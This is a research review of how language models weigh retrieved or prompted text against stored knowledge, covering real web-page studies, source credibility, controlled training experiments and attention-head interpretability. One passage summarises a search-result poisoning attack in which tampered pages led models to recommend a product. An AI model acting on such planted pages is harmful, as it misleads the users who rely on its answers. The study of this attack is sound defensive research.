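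Real pages contradict each other more often than these figures might suggest. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites one study in which the web paragraphs retrieved for 57.2% of real questions disagreed, and another in which about 70% of passages from a commercial search engine lacked the answer. But some disagreements disappear on a closer reading. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, searched for pages on both sides of the question "Are Coral snakes found in Africa?" One page correctly answered yes about Old World coral snakes, and the other correctly described where coral snakes live in the southern United States.

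### Right and wrong pages

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the usual experiment. They started with questions that a model got wrong closed-book, then gave it a real passage containing the right answer. One model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, for example, and the passage said cholera. The researchers used six standard question sets and left out any closed-book answer that the passage didn't contradict. These are averages over the six sets:

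| Model | Kept its wrong answer | Changed to the right one | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6% | 77.0% | 21.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.2% | 77.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 80.6% | 15.9% |

The models did better than the table suggests. The researchers read 100 of Mixtral's "other wrong answers" on Natural Questions and found that 23 were correct and 42 were just in the wrong format. GPT-3.5's averages give a memorization ratio of about 4%, close to the 3.7% that Xie and colleagues found for ChatGPT after two contrary passages.

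Kortukov and colleagues contrast their results with the retention rates of up to 75% that Longpre and colleagues found, and conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant problem in practice. But we can't tell from this comparison whether real text made the difference, because the studies differed in other ways. The models in the older study had trained on the questions and their stored answers were right, while the stored answers in the newer study were all wrong and may often have been guesses. Most of the newer study's prompts also instructed the model to extract its answer directly from the context. The scoring method affects the rates too, since Llama 2 7B appeared to keep its answer on 7.3% of Natural Questions, instead of 1.4%, with exact matching and no filtering.

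Longer pages produced much less updating. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, collected 920 pairs of web pages that take opposite sides on health questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. The pages average 2,347 words. Each model answered yes or no, first without a page and then with a page that was right or wrong according to the scientific evidence. The table shows how often four of the models were right:

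| Model | No page | Correct page | Wrong page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |

When Llama 3.1 8B started with the wrong answer and read a correct page, it stayed wrong 66.5% of the time. Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further training on medical text, stayed wrong 38.3% of the time. Trouble with reading long pages explains this better than over-reliance on stored knowledge, the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. A model that answered yes or no at random would stay wrong half the time. Llama also became less accurate overall when it read correct pages, and both models did best when the pages were short.

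GPT-4o did not have this problem with correct pages. When it read only a wrong page, it still gave the right answer 64.5% of the time, even though the prompt told it to answer from the context. In experiments with a single false sentence, the strongest models almost never resisted like this. Some of this resistance may come from a tendency to answer "no", which is the right answer for 73.5% of the pairs. The wrong pages may also have been vaguer than the correct ones.

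### When the document mentions the stored answer

Kortukov and colleagues examined the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer after being shown a passage with the correct one. One passage said that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. When asked for the main performer, the model still answered Beyoncé, as it had without the passage. For Llama 2 7B, the answer it had given without the passage appeared somewhere in the passage in 32% to 88% of such failures, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases.

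The researchers call this parametric bias. Llama 2 7B's failure rate rose by 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points when the passage contained its stored answer. On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that the model usually changed its wrong answer, keeping it about 9.4% of the time when the passage contained it and 0.6% when it didn't.

Some difference of this kind is inevitable, because a model that always copies a name from the passage can repeat its stored answer only if the passage contains that answer. If such a model misread the halftime passage and picked one of the two guests at random, it would appear to have kept "Beyoncé" half the time.

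To test whether the name itself was responsible, the researchers blanked out its first part wherever it appeared. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B then kept its stored answer half as often (0.7% instead of 1.4%), but it gave other wrong answers instead, so its share of right answers didn't rise. This suggests that the model hadn't understood the passage, and the researchers also suspect that limited reading ability explains some of the failures.

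They also added the stored answer after the passage, with the label "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer on 12.5% of Natural Questions, and its share of right answers fell by 9.5 points. GPT-3.5's share of right answers fell by 8.9 points, but it returned to its stored answer only 1.6 points more often, so the added text mostly disrupted its reading in general. The researchers did not report a test with a different wrong answer in the same place, which would show whether it matters that the model had stored the added one.

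These findings suggest another explanation for the name-swap results, which Xie and colleagues attributed to incoherence. A swap can leave behind part of the original name, or another form of it, which the model can then copy. In their example about London and the Washington Monument, the swapped sentence still contains "Washington". A passage written from scratch for the new answer has no traces of the original, so models could accept it more often even if coherence made no difference to them. This explanation doesn't cover the cases in which a swap removed every trace of the original answer.

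Kortukov and colleagues also suggest that parametric bias may explain why models reading passages on both sides often prefer the one that supports their stored answer. Such a prompt always contains the stored answer, whereas a prompt with only contrary passages normally doesn't. That would help explain why ChatGPT chose its stored answer no less often when Xie and colleagues cut the supporting passage down to a bare statement, though it chose the contrary answer less often when they did the same to that answer's passage. But both answers were in the prompt, so the model must also respond more readily to the one it has stored.

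A model's stored answer often appears in real pages, especially when a fact has changed. Kortukov and colleagues checked the source pages for FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers are updated over time, and found the answer the model gave without documents on 23% to 34% of them. Between 44% and 62% of those answers were wrong, so roughly 10% to 21% of the pages contained a wrong answer that the model had stored, such as the name of a previous office-holder.

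### What makes a page convincing

Wan and colleagues studied which features of a page make a model more likely to agree with it than with an opposing page. They used contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and put one paragraph from each side in the prompt. They instructed the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, to use only the information in the text. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the other side and tested each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these tests in which the model's answer agreed with it.

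Paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. Readability and the number of different words made no difference. The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, either had no effect on a paragraph's win rate or lowered it. Opening a paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, substantially raised its win rate, although this adds no evidence.

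"Convincing" here therefore means only that a paragraph had a high win rate, not that the model rated its argument as good. Another successful edit added one sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, which may have made its answer easier to find. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had already removed paragraphs whose position the model misidentified when it was given them alone. But models' ratings of how persuasive a paragraph was had little to do with its win rate.

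The finding that references don't help seems to conflict with the 2026 finding by Du, Kümpel and colleagues that appeals to authority make a false sentence more effective. An appeal to authority may matter more when the model has only one sentence to go on. The models in the two studies are also about two years apart.

Hagström and colleagues looked for similar features in DRUID, where each prompt contained a claim and a single text. The model chose between "True", "False" and "None", and the researchers compared its probabilities with and without the text. For each answer, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

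Δ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if the probability rose, and (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ if it fell.

Here p₀ is the probability without the text and p₁ the probability with it. The score, called ACU, averages the three changes after reversing the sign for the two answers that the text opposes. Suppose a text refutes a claim, and the probability of "True" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, "False" rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and "None" falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Each probability has moved half as far as it could in the direction the text supports, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the probabilities moved, on average, away from what the text supports.

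On the synthetic sets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B used texts that supported the claim in the prompt much more than texts that refuted it. Refuting texts often had negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were rare and supporting texts had less influence, so synthetic data exaggerate both effects. This preference for supporting text differs from confirmation bias, because the supporting texts in CounterFact back false claims that usually contradict what the models have stored.

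No single feature of a text strongly predicted how much the models used it in DRUID. The clearest pattern was that both models made more use of refuting texts from fact-checking sites. These texts tend to discuss the claim directly and in assertive language, which fits the experiments by Wan and colleagues, where relevance was important. Llama made less use of long refuting texts. References to outside sources and the number of words shared with the claim mattered little, although shared words had predicted the use of supporting passages in ConflictQA.

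*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 11 models, including GPT-4.1, shows how weak these relationships are. It measured how often models gave the answer that a conflicting text called for. In DRUID, this had a correlation of −0.01 with the text's length and −0.13 with its word overlap with the claim. On name-swapped Natural Questions, the correlations were −0.21 and −0.08. Synthetic data also exaggerated the benefits of better prompting. A carefully chosen prompt made every model follow conflicting CounterFact sentences almost perfectly, but it brought no comparable improvement on Natural Questions or DRUID.

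Relevance may still matter even though the correlations in DRUID are weak. The search software had already kept only the most relevant paragraphs, so relevance varied little. The people who labelled the texts also disagreed fairly often, which weakens any correlation. Features also occur together in real texts, as when a fact-checking article is direct, assertive and full of arguments.

### Does it matter who the source is?

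Models do respond to the type of source when they have no other basis for choosing between claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. But repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse these preferences.

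The models had no stored answers about these invented subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trusted source can make a model accept a claim that contradicts what it knows. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models have a similar preference for real news brands. The brand affected which stories they selected more than the content did, but a model can select a story without accepting its claims.

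A well-known name doesn't necessarily make a false report more credible. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), from November, gives the share of false news claims that four models accepted:

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
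| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Crediting the copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News did not raise acceptance in any of the four models, and Phi-4 and Gemini Pro accepted fewer claims than when the copies came from other outlets. The note about a shared source stopped Gemini Pro from accepting any of the false claims but made little difference to Llama 3.2 and Phi-4. Such a note can also lead a model to reject true news.

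### Popularity, coherence and confirmation bias in real documents

Popularity has the least direct support, because none of the web-page tests described here sorted questions by page views. Marjanović and colleagues found that page views predicted resistance, but half of their Wikipedia passages had one name swapped for another.

The closest substitute for fact popularity is the model's confidence in its closed-book answer. In the 2025 tests by Hagström and colleagues, more confidence went with less acceptance of conflicting CounterFact sentences (correlation −0.44). The correlation was only 0.09 on name-swapped Natural Questions, and it was 0.26 on DRUID, where more confidence went with more acceptance. The DRUID figure is hard to interpret because many of the "conflicting" texts were just insufficient, so the right response was "None". Instruction-tuned models were better at giving that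 response, and they may also have been more confident. Still, neither the Natural Questions result nor the DRUID result suggests that confidence makes a model more likely to keep its stored answer when real text contradicts it.

The evidence on coherence is mixed. Models nearly always gave up wrong answers after reading the short, real passages used by Kortukov and colleagues, but the study had no incoherent versions for comparison. The direct comparison still depends on text written for the experiment. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested whether 12 recent models would recommend a product after an attacker had tampered with the top three search results. The attack worked 38% of the time when it replaced a name in the pages and 78% of the time when it used entirely new pages. New pages worked better on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. This supports the older finding that written-out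 text works better than a name swap, though a product recommendation needn't contradict anything the model has stored. The incorrect health pages are evidence against the broader claim that coherent text persuades models, because GPT-4o mostly gave the right answer after reading one of these ordinary web pages.

Confirmation bias explains the results of the same health test poorly. Zhang and colleagues also gave models the correct and wrong pages together. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 94.5% with the correct page first and to 81.1% with the wrong page first, so it must often have sided with a page that contradicted its stored answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 59.6% with the correct page first and to 54.4% with the wrong page first, so it gave up many right answers even though one of the pages supported them. The instruction to answer from the context may have hidden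 some bias in both models. In Naphade's tests with web documents, larger models generally changed their probabilities less, but the evidence was almost evenly balanced. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly preferred its stored answer, but this strong preference has so far appeared only with passages that language models wrote or researchers selected to match that answer. The best evidence from real documents is the much smaller effect of a stored name that happens to be on the page.

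## Training experiments and the inside of the model

Most of the evidence that models resist contradictions of popular facts comes from finished models, whose developers had already chosen the training text. Facts that appear often there also tend to be older and simpler than rare ones, and the documents that mention them disagree less. If a model resists a false claim about the capital of France more than one about the author of an obscure novel, any of these differences could be the cause. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, point out that studies of finished models can measure which kind of evidence a model favors but can't trace that preference to the training data.

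The fictitious documents in *MemoReason* avoid part of this problem, because Tighidet and colleagues changed the names in each text but kept its structure. However, they compared real names with nonexistent ones rather than frequent facts with rare ones. To show that frequency itself matters, researchers have to train a model on text in which they control how often each fact appears.

### A corpus of invented people

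In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small 8-layer model from scratch on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. (This is a different team from Kim, Kim and Thorne, who tested models against Bayes' rule.) They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university and field of study at random. Because the details are random, the university of a person who appears often in the training data is no older, simpler or easier to guess than that of a person who appears rarely.

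During training, the researchers regularly tested whether the model could recall a detail with no context, whether it could read a detail about a new person from a paragraph in the prompt, and which answer it gave when a paragraph contradicted what it had learned. The test questions used different wording from the training text. The researchers then added three properties of ordinary web text to the corpus, one after another:

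| Training text | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| One biography of each person per document | Recall stored details, but not read new ones from the prompt |
| Two differently worded biographies of each person per document | Do both, and follow the context in a conflict |
| The same, with 1% of details altered in the first biography | Switch to stored answers as training went on, but lose much of its ability to use context |
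| The same, with some people far more frequent than others | Keep stored answers about frequent people and follow the context on rare ones |

The second row shows that confidence alone doesn't make a model resist contradictory text. Without context, the model in that row gave the correct stored detail an average probability of 99.8%, yet it consistently followed a paragraph that contradicted that detail.

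A small amount of inconsistency changed this. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that during training, the model has to predict each detail in the second biography, and it can either copy the detail from the first or recall it from its weights. If the text is fully consistent, copying always works. If 1% of the details in the first biography are wrong, copying works 99% of the time, while the model trained on such text gave the correct stored detail a probability of 99.7%. Recall is then slightly more reliable, so training favours it. For people who rarely appear in the training text, recall is much less than 99% reliable, so copying remains the better choice. A model trained this way learns to approximate Bayes' rule without being taught it.

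The last row of the table shows the direct test of frequency. The researchers made each person's frequency proportional to 1 divided by their rank, so the most frequent person appeared twice as often as the second and 50,000 times as often as the last. The top 5% of people therefore accounted for about 74% of all appearances and the bottom 5% for less than 0.5%. As training continued, the model came to rely more on its stored answers than on the context for the top 5%, but it kept following the context for the bottom 5%.

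The model could correctly recall some details about rare people without context, but gave the contrary answer when a paragraph contradicted those details, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the result for this group. In these cases, the model had stored the fact but followed the paragraph instead. Studies of already trained models have struggled to distinguish such cases from guesses.

Having rare people in the training data also kept the model from losing its ability to use context. When 1% of details were altered, the final model reported new people's details from the prompt correctly 31.5% of the time if everyone had been equally frequent in training, and 84.0% of the time if frequencies had been unequal. In the model trained on equal frequencies, attention had gradually moved from the relevant detail in the prompt to the person's name in the question, even for new people about whom the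 model had stored nothing.

This is the best evidence that frequency causes resistance, but the effect appeared only under some conditions. A model trained on unequal frequencies without any inconsistency mostly followed the context, however confident it was. The model developed no recall at all when the researchers made frequencies much more unequal, or when they doubled the number of people but kept frequencies equal. The experiment also did not test coherence, because the contrary paragraphs differed from the originals only in the details the researchers replaced.

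### From the small model to real ones

Kim and colleagues checked whether real models develop in the same order by testing publicly released copies of the Pythia models from many points in training. In tests with false statements about capitals, Pythia also learned to use context before it could recall facts well. When the two conflicted, it followed the context at first and later moved toward stored answers. The shift was larger in larger models. This supports the account, but it is again a correlation, since nobody varied Pythia's training text.

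Later training can reverse the preference. Kim and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, another open model, and trained both on a public set of instructions and answers:

| Model | Stored answers before | After | Contrary answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 86.8% | 18.3% | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 55.1% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

They suggest that instruction data encourages models to follow the text they receive, but that can't be true of all such data. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave stored answers 20.9 points more often than the base models, averaged over six kinds of fact, while in Qwen3 further training lowered the rate by 12.7 points.

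Kim and colleagues changed how much the small model followed the context by varying only the consistency of its later training text. Five hundred steps on consistent biographies made the model follow the context more. Inconsistent biographies made it follow the context less, especially on facts it was confident about. Removing repetition and contradictions from training text may therefore also change how a model handles conflicts between the context and what it knows.

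This suggests another possible reason why Qwen3 14B's base model kept its learned answer equally rarely for frequent and rare capitals. If its training text was unusually consistent, the model might follow the context however well it had learned a fact. But smaller Qwen3 models show the frequency effect, so consistent text can't fully explain this unless the developers prepared the text differently for each size.

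### Other experiments that control the training text

Other training studies also suggest that recall and context use compete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied models that first learn to answer from the prompt and later switch to a mixture of stored and prompt information. The two strategies cooperate as well as compete, because they share some internal parts and the early one could not develop quickly without the slow growth of the later one. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), researchers trained models of four sizes with different limits on how much text a model could see at once. Scores on closed-book questions rose as the limit increased to a medium length, then fell. One possible explanation is that models store fewer facts when they have more useful text to draw on, although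 the length of the text only roughly measures its usefulness.

Liao and Liang's own experiment shows why such studies need careful interpretation. They trained small models on artificial documents that state a value several times and then replace it once with a new one. The correct answer is always the newest value, which is also the one stated least often, so a model can succeed by following either rule. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate. The researchers then edited the documents so that the two rules pointed to different values. In 13 of the 25 training conditions, models that differed only in their random seed behaved very differently. In the most extreme condition, the model's answers matched the "least often" rule on 10% of documents in one run, 48% in another and 98% in a third.

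These conflicts were all within the prompt, but in general, training text can determine which rule a model follows only if it contains cases where the rules give different answers. The inconsistent biographies contain such cases, because copying and recall disagree on 1% of details. The fully consistent biographies contain almost none, because once a model knows a detail, copying and recall produce the same word. The preference for context in that condition may therefore depend on which ability happened to develop first, and we need repeated runs before we can rely on it.

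The same experiment is evidence against the idea that transformers must favour repeated claims. In Liao and Liang's documents, a repeated value was always out of date. When models had trained on documents with at least five copies of the old value, removing all but one copy usually made them more likely to give that value. Ordinary models may therefore favour repeated claims because people repeat true statements more often than false ones in the text these models train on.

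Researchers can control the consistency and style of training text, just as they can control frequency. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies conflicts between facts within the weights, using biographies of 1,000 invented people with contradictory records and 1,000 with consistent ones. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on conflicting biographies in different styles and found that they tended to learn the formal version. Neither study varied how well the details of a contrary passage fit its claim, so there is still no training experiment on coherence like the one on frequency.

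### How two answers compete inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads within a layer bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token by how closely the final list matches a list stored for that token, so the layers' additions determine whether "Warsaw" or "London" scores higher.

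Studies of these parts mostly show where the choice between two answers becomes visible. They don't explain why coherent text is more persuasive, and only one is directly relevant to frequency.

For a question about a capital, some heads bring the country's name to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one such head that also partly turns the country into its capital on the way. Other heads copy names from earlier in the prompt. Yu and colleagues measured which side each head supports with the formula

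support for London = r · (u_London − u_Warsaw),

where r is what the head adds to the residual stream and each u is the list of numbers for that city's name. A positive result means that the head favours the false capital in the prompt, and a negative one that it favours the stored capital.

Yu and colleagues selected two of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B, a "memory head" that consistently favoured stored capitals and an "in-context head" that favoured the false ones. They then multiplied the output of each by a constant. The most successful change, multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7, raised the share of answers giving the false capital from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share giving the true one from 43% to 4%. A negative multiplier makes the head work against the stored answer, which has a stronger effect than switching it off. The result therefore shows that the head can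 control which capital the model gives, but not that it normally does so.

The opposite change was much harder, as strengthening the memory head only raised how often the model answered with the true capital from 43% to 50%. The researchers suggest that much of the stored fact may come from the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network, which they did not change.

They also tested whether the model still kept frequent countries' capitals more often than rare ones'. It no longer did when they reversed the memory head, but it still did when they strengthened the in-context head instead. We would expect this if frequency strengthens the memory head's contribution. But reversing the memory head cut true capitals to 4% of answers, which left little room for any trend. Directly comparing the head's output for frequent and rare countries would give better evidence.

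The memory head handles only some kinds of fact. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and the same multipliers failed on CounterFact, which covers other kinds of fact, such as which company developed a product. They made both the stored and the contrary answers less common, and more replies matched neither.

### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues tested whether heads have fixed roles at all. Using a small Gemma model and the capitals questions from ParaConflict, their set of six kinds of fact, they switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of the false and true capitals changed. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the false answer after a single false sentence:

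| Head removed | False capital, after the sentence | False capital, after the paragraph | True capital, after the sentence | True capital, after the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 in layer 8 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Head 6 in layer 15 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Head 3 in layer 9 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Head 5 in layer 13 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

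After a single sentence, removing any of the four heads made the false capital more likely, but after a coherent paragraph, removing either of the last two made it less likely. Li and colleagues call these "context heads", although a head whose removal makes the false answer more likely would normally count as a memory head.

They conclude that one head can carry both stored and context information, and that its effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Part of the reversal may have a simpler cause. After the false paragraph, the true capital had a probability of only 0.03, which almost any damage to the network can raise, while the false capital's high probability had more room to fall than to rise. This could also explain why removing nearly any layer raised the true capital's probability after the false paragraph and lowered it when there was no false text. It doesn't explain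 the first two heads, because removing them still raised the false capital's probability after the false paragraph.

Switching off more components did not always help more. Switching off the one whose removal helped most raised the true capital's probability after the paragraph from 0.03 to 0.12. Switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changes in early layers alter the input to later heads, so changes that help separately can cancel out when combined.

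Li and colleagues designed their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), to avoid these problems. It uses only attention heads that help the model give its stored answer in all three conditions, whether the prompt contains no conflict, a false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. It runs the model once to record the output of those heads, then runs it again with a scaled copy of that output added. This restored many stored answers, even after coherent paragraphs. The weights therefore still held facts that the model had stopped giving as answers, but the experiment doesn't identify what in the paragraphs caused the change.

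*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* describes a simpler method of control that doesn't depend on individual heads. The researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token for questions asked alone and for the same questions after a contradicting passage, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at a single layer. On name-swapped Natural Questions, the change raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of stored answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 32.8% to 80.9%.

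Adding the direction raised Llama's share of stored answers most on hard questions, where the model had resisted the prompt least. The share rose from 12.4% to 49.8% on hard questions and from 42.6% to 62.4% on easy ones. On many hard questions, the model had therefore followed the prompt despite having an answer stored. Stronger evidence in the prompt lowered the share of stored answers with or without the added direction. Adding the direction can shift the balance between stored knowledge and the prompt, but nobody has shown that a fact's frequency normally affects answers through this direction.

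### Late layers and entropy neurons

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to find the depth at which the two answers separate. This technique takes the residual stream after each layer and scores the next token as if that layer were the last. Over 500 prompts per condition, the true and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family. The model may have made the choice earlier, because the logit lens can miss a choice that earlier layers represent in a form the final scoring step can't read.

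In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, a few units in the last layer that change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible words but have little effect on their ranking. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) had linked these neurons to copying, because disabling an attention head that copies repeated text made one of them less active. Tighidet and colleagues suspected that the neurons suppress copying, and tested this by fixing their output at its average value.

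The prompts stated a false fact and then repeated the sentence without its last word. In Microsoft's Phi-1.5, when 12 entropy neurons were held constant, 2.5% of the replies that had matched neither the stored answer nor the false one changed to the false answer, compared with 0.3% for randomly chosen neurons. Only 0.4% of stored answers changed to the false one, against 0.2% for random neurons, and 99.5% didn't change at all. The researchers say the neurons play a significant role in choosing between sources. The difference from random neurons in Phi-1.5 is real but far too small to account for the behaviour in earlier sections, and in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B it is harder to distinguish from chance.

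### Does the model erase the stored answer or turn away from it?

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, studied the residual stream as a whole. They gave three models multiple-choice exam questions along with false information, in 1,500 trials in total, and kept the cases where a model first answered correctly and then switched to the false answer. They wanted to know whether the false information makes the residual stream vector longer, so that the right answer's share of it shrinks, or changes its direction.

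The final scoring step ignores the length of the list, so the right answer's score depends only on direction:

score = (x / |x|) · w,

where x is the residual stream, |x| its length and w the list for the right answer. Suppose the contrary text adds something at right angles to w. The score then shrinks by the ratio of the old length to the new one. In Llama 3.1 8B that ratio was 0.978, which would lower the score by only about 2%. In the other two models, the residual stream became slightly shorter. Dilution therefore can't explain why the right answer's score collapsed, and a change of direction must account for nearly all of it.

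Zhang and Lin measured the angle between the change in the residual stream and the direction of the right answer. A cosine of −1 would mean that the text moves the residual stream directly away from the right answer, and 0 would mean that the change is perpendicular to that direction. The averages were −0.060 for Llama, −0.115 for Qwen3 4B and −0.146 for GLM-4 9B. They conclude that the model bypasses the stored answer and leaves it intact, so it only simulates accepting the claim.

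The measurements don't support a claim that strong. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so we would expect values near zero by default. The measured values are several times larger than that, which suggests a real push against the right answer. The researchers also report that the angle explains 90% of the variation in how far the score fell in Qwen3 and 87% in GLM-4. But the score measures how well the residual stream lines up with the right answer, so the two are bound to be closely related. Reading a prompt also never changes a model's weights, so the stored fact would remain intact whatever the angle.

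Zhang and Lin kept only cases in which the model accepted the contradicting claim, so their results can't show how those cases differ from ones in which it rejected the claim. Explaining the behaviour would require both kinds of case. It would also require tracing how the same heads and layers process frequent and rare facts, or passages that differ only in how well their details fit together.
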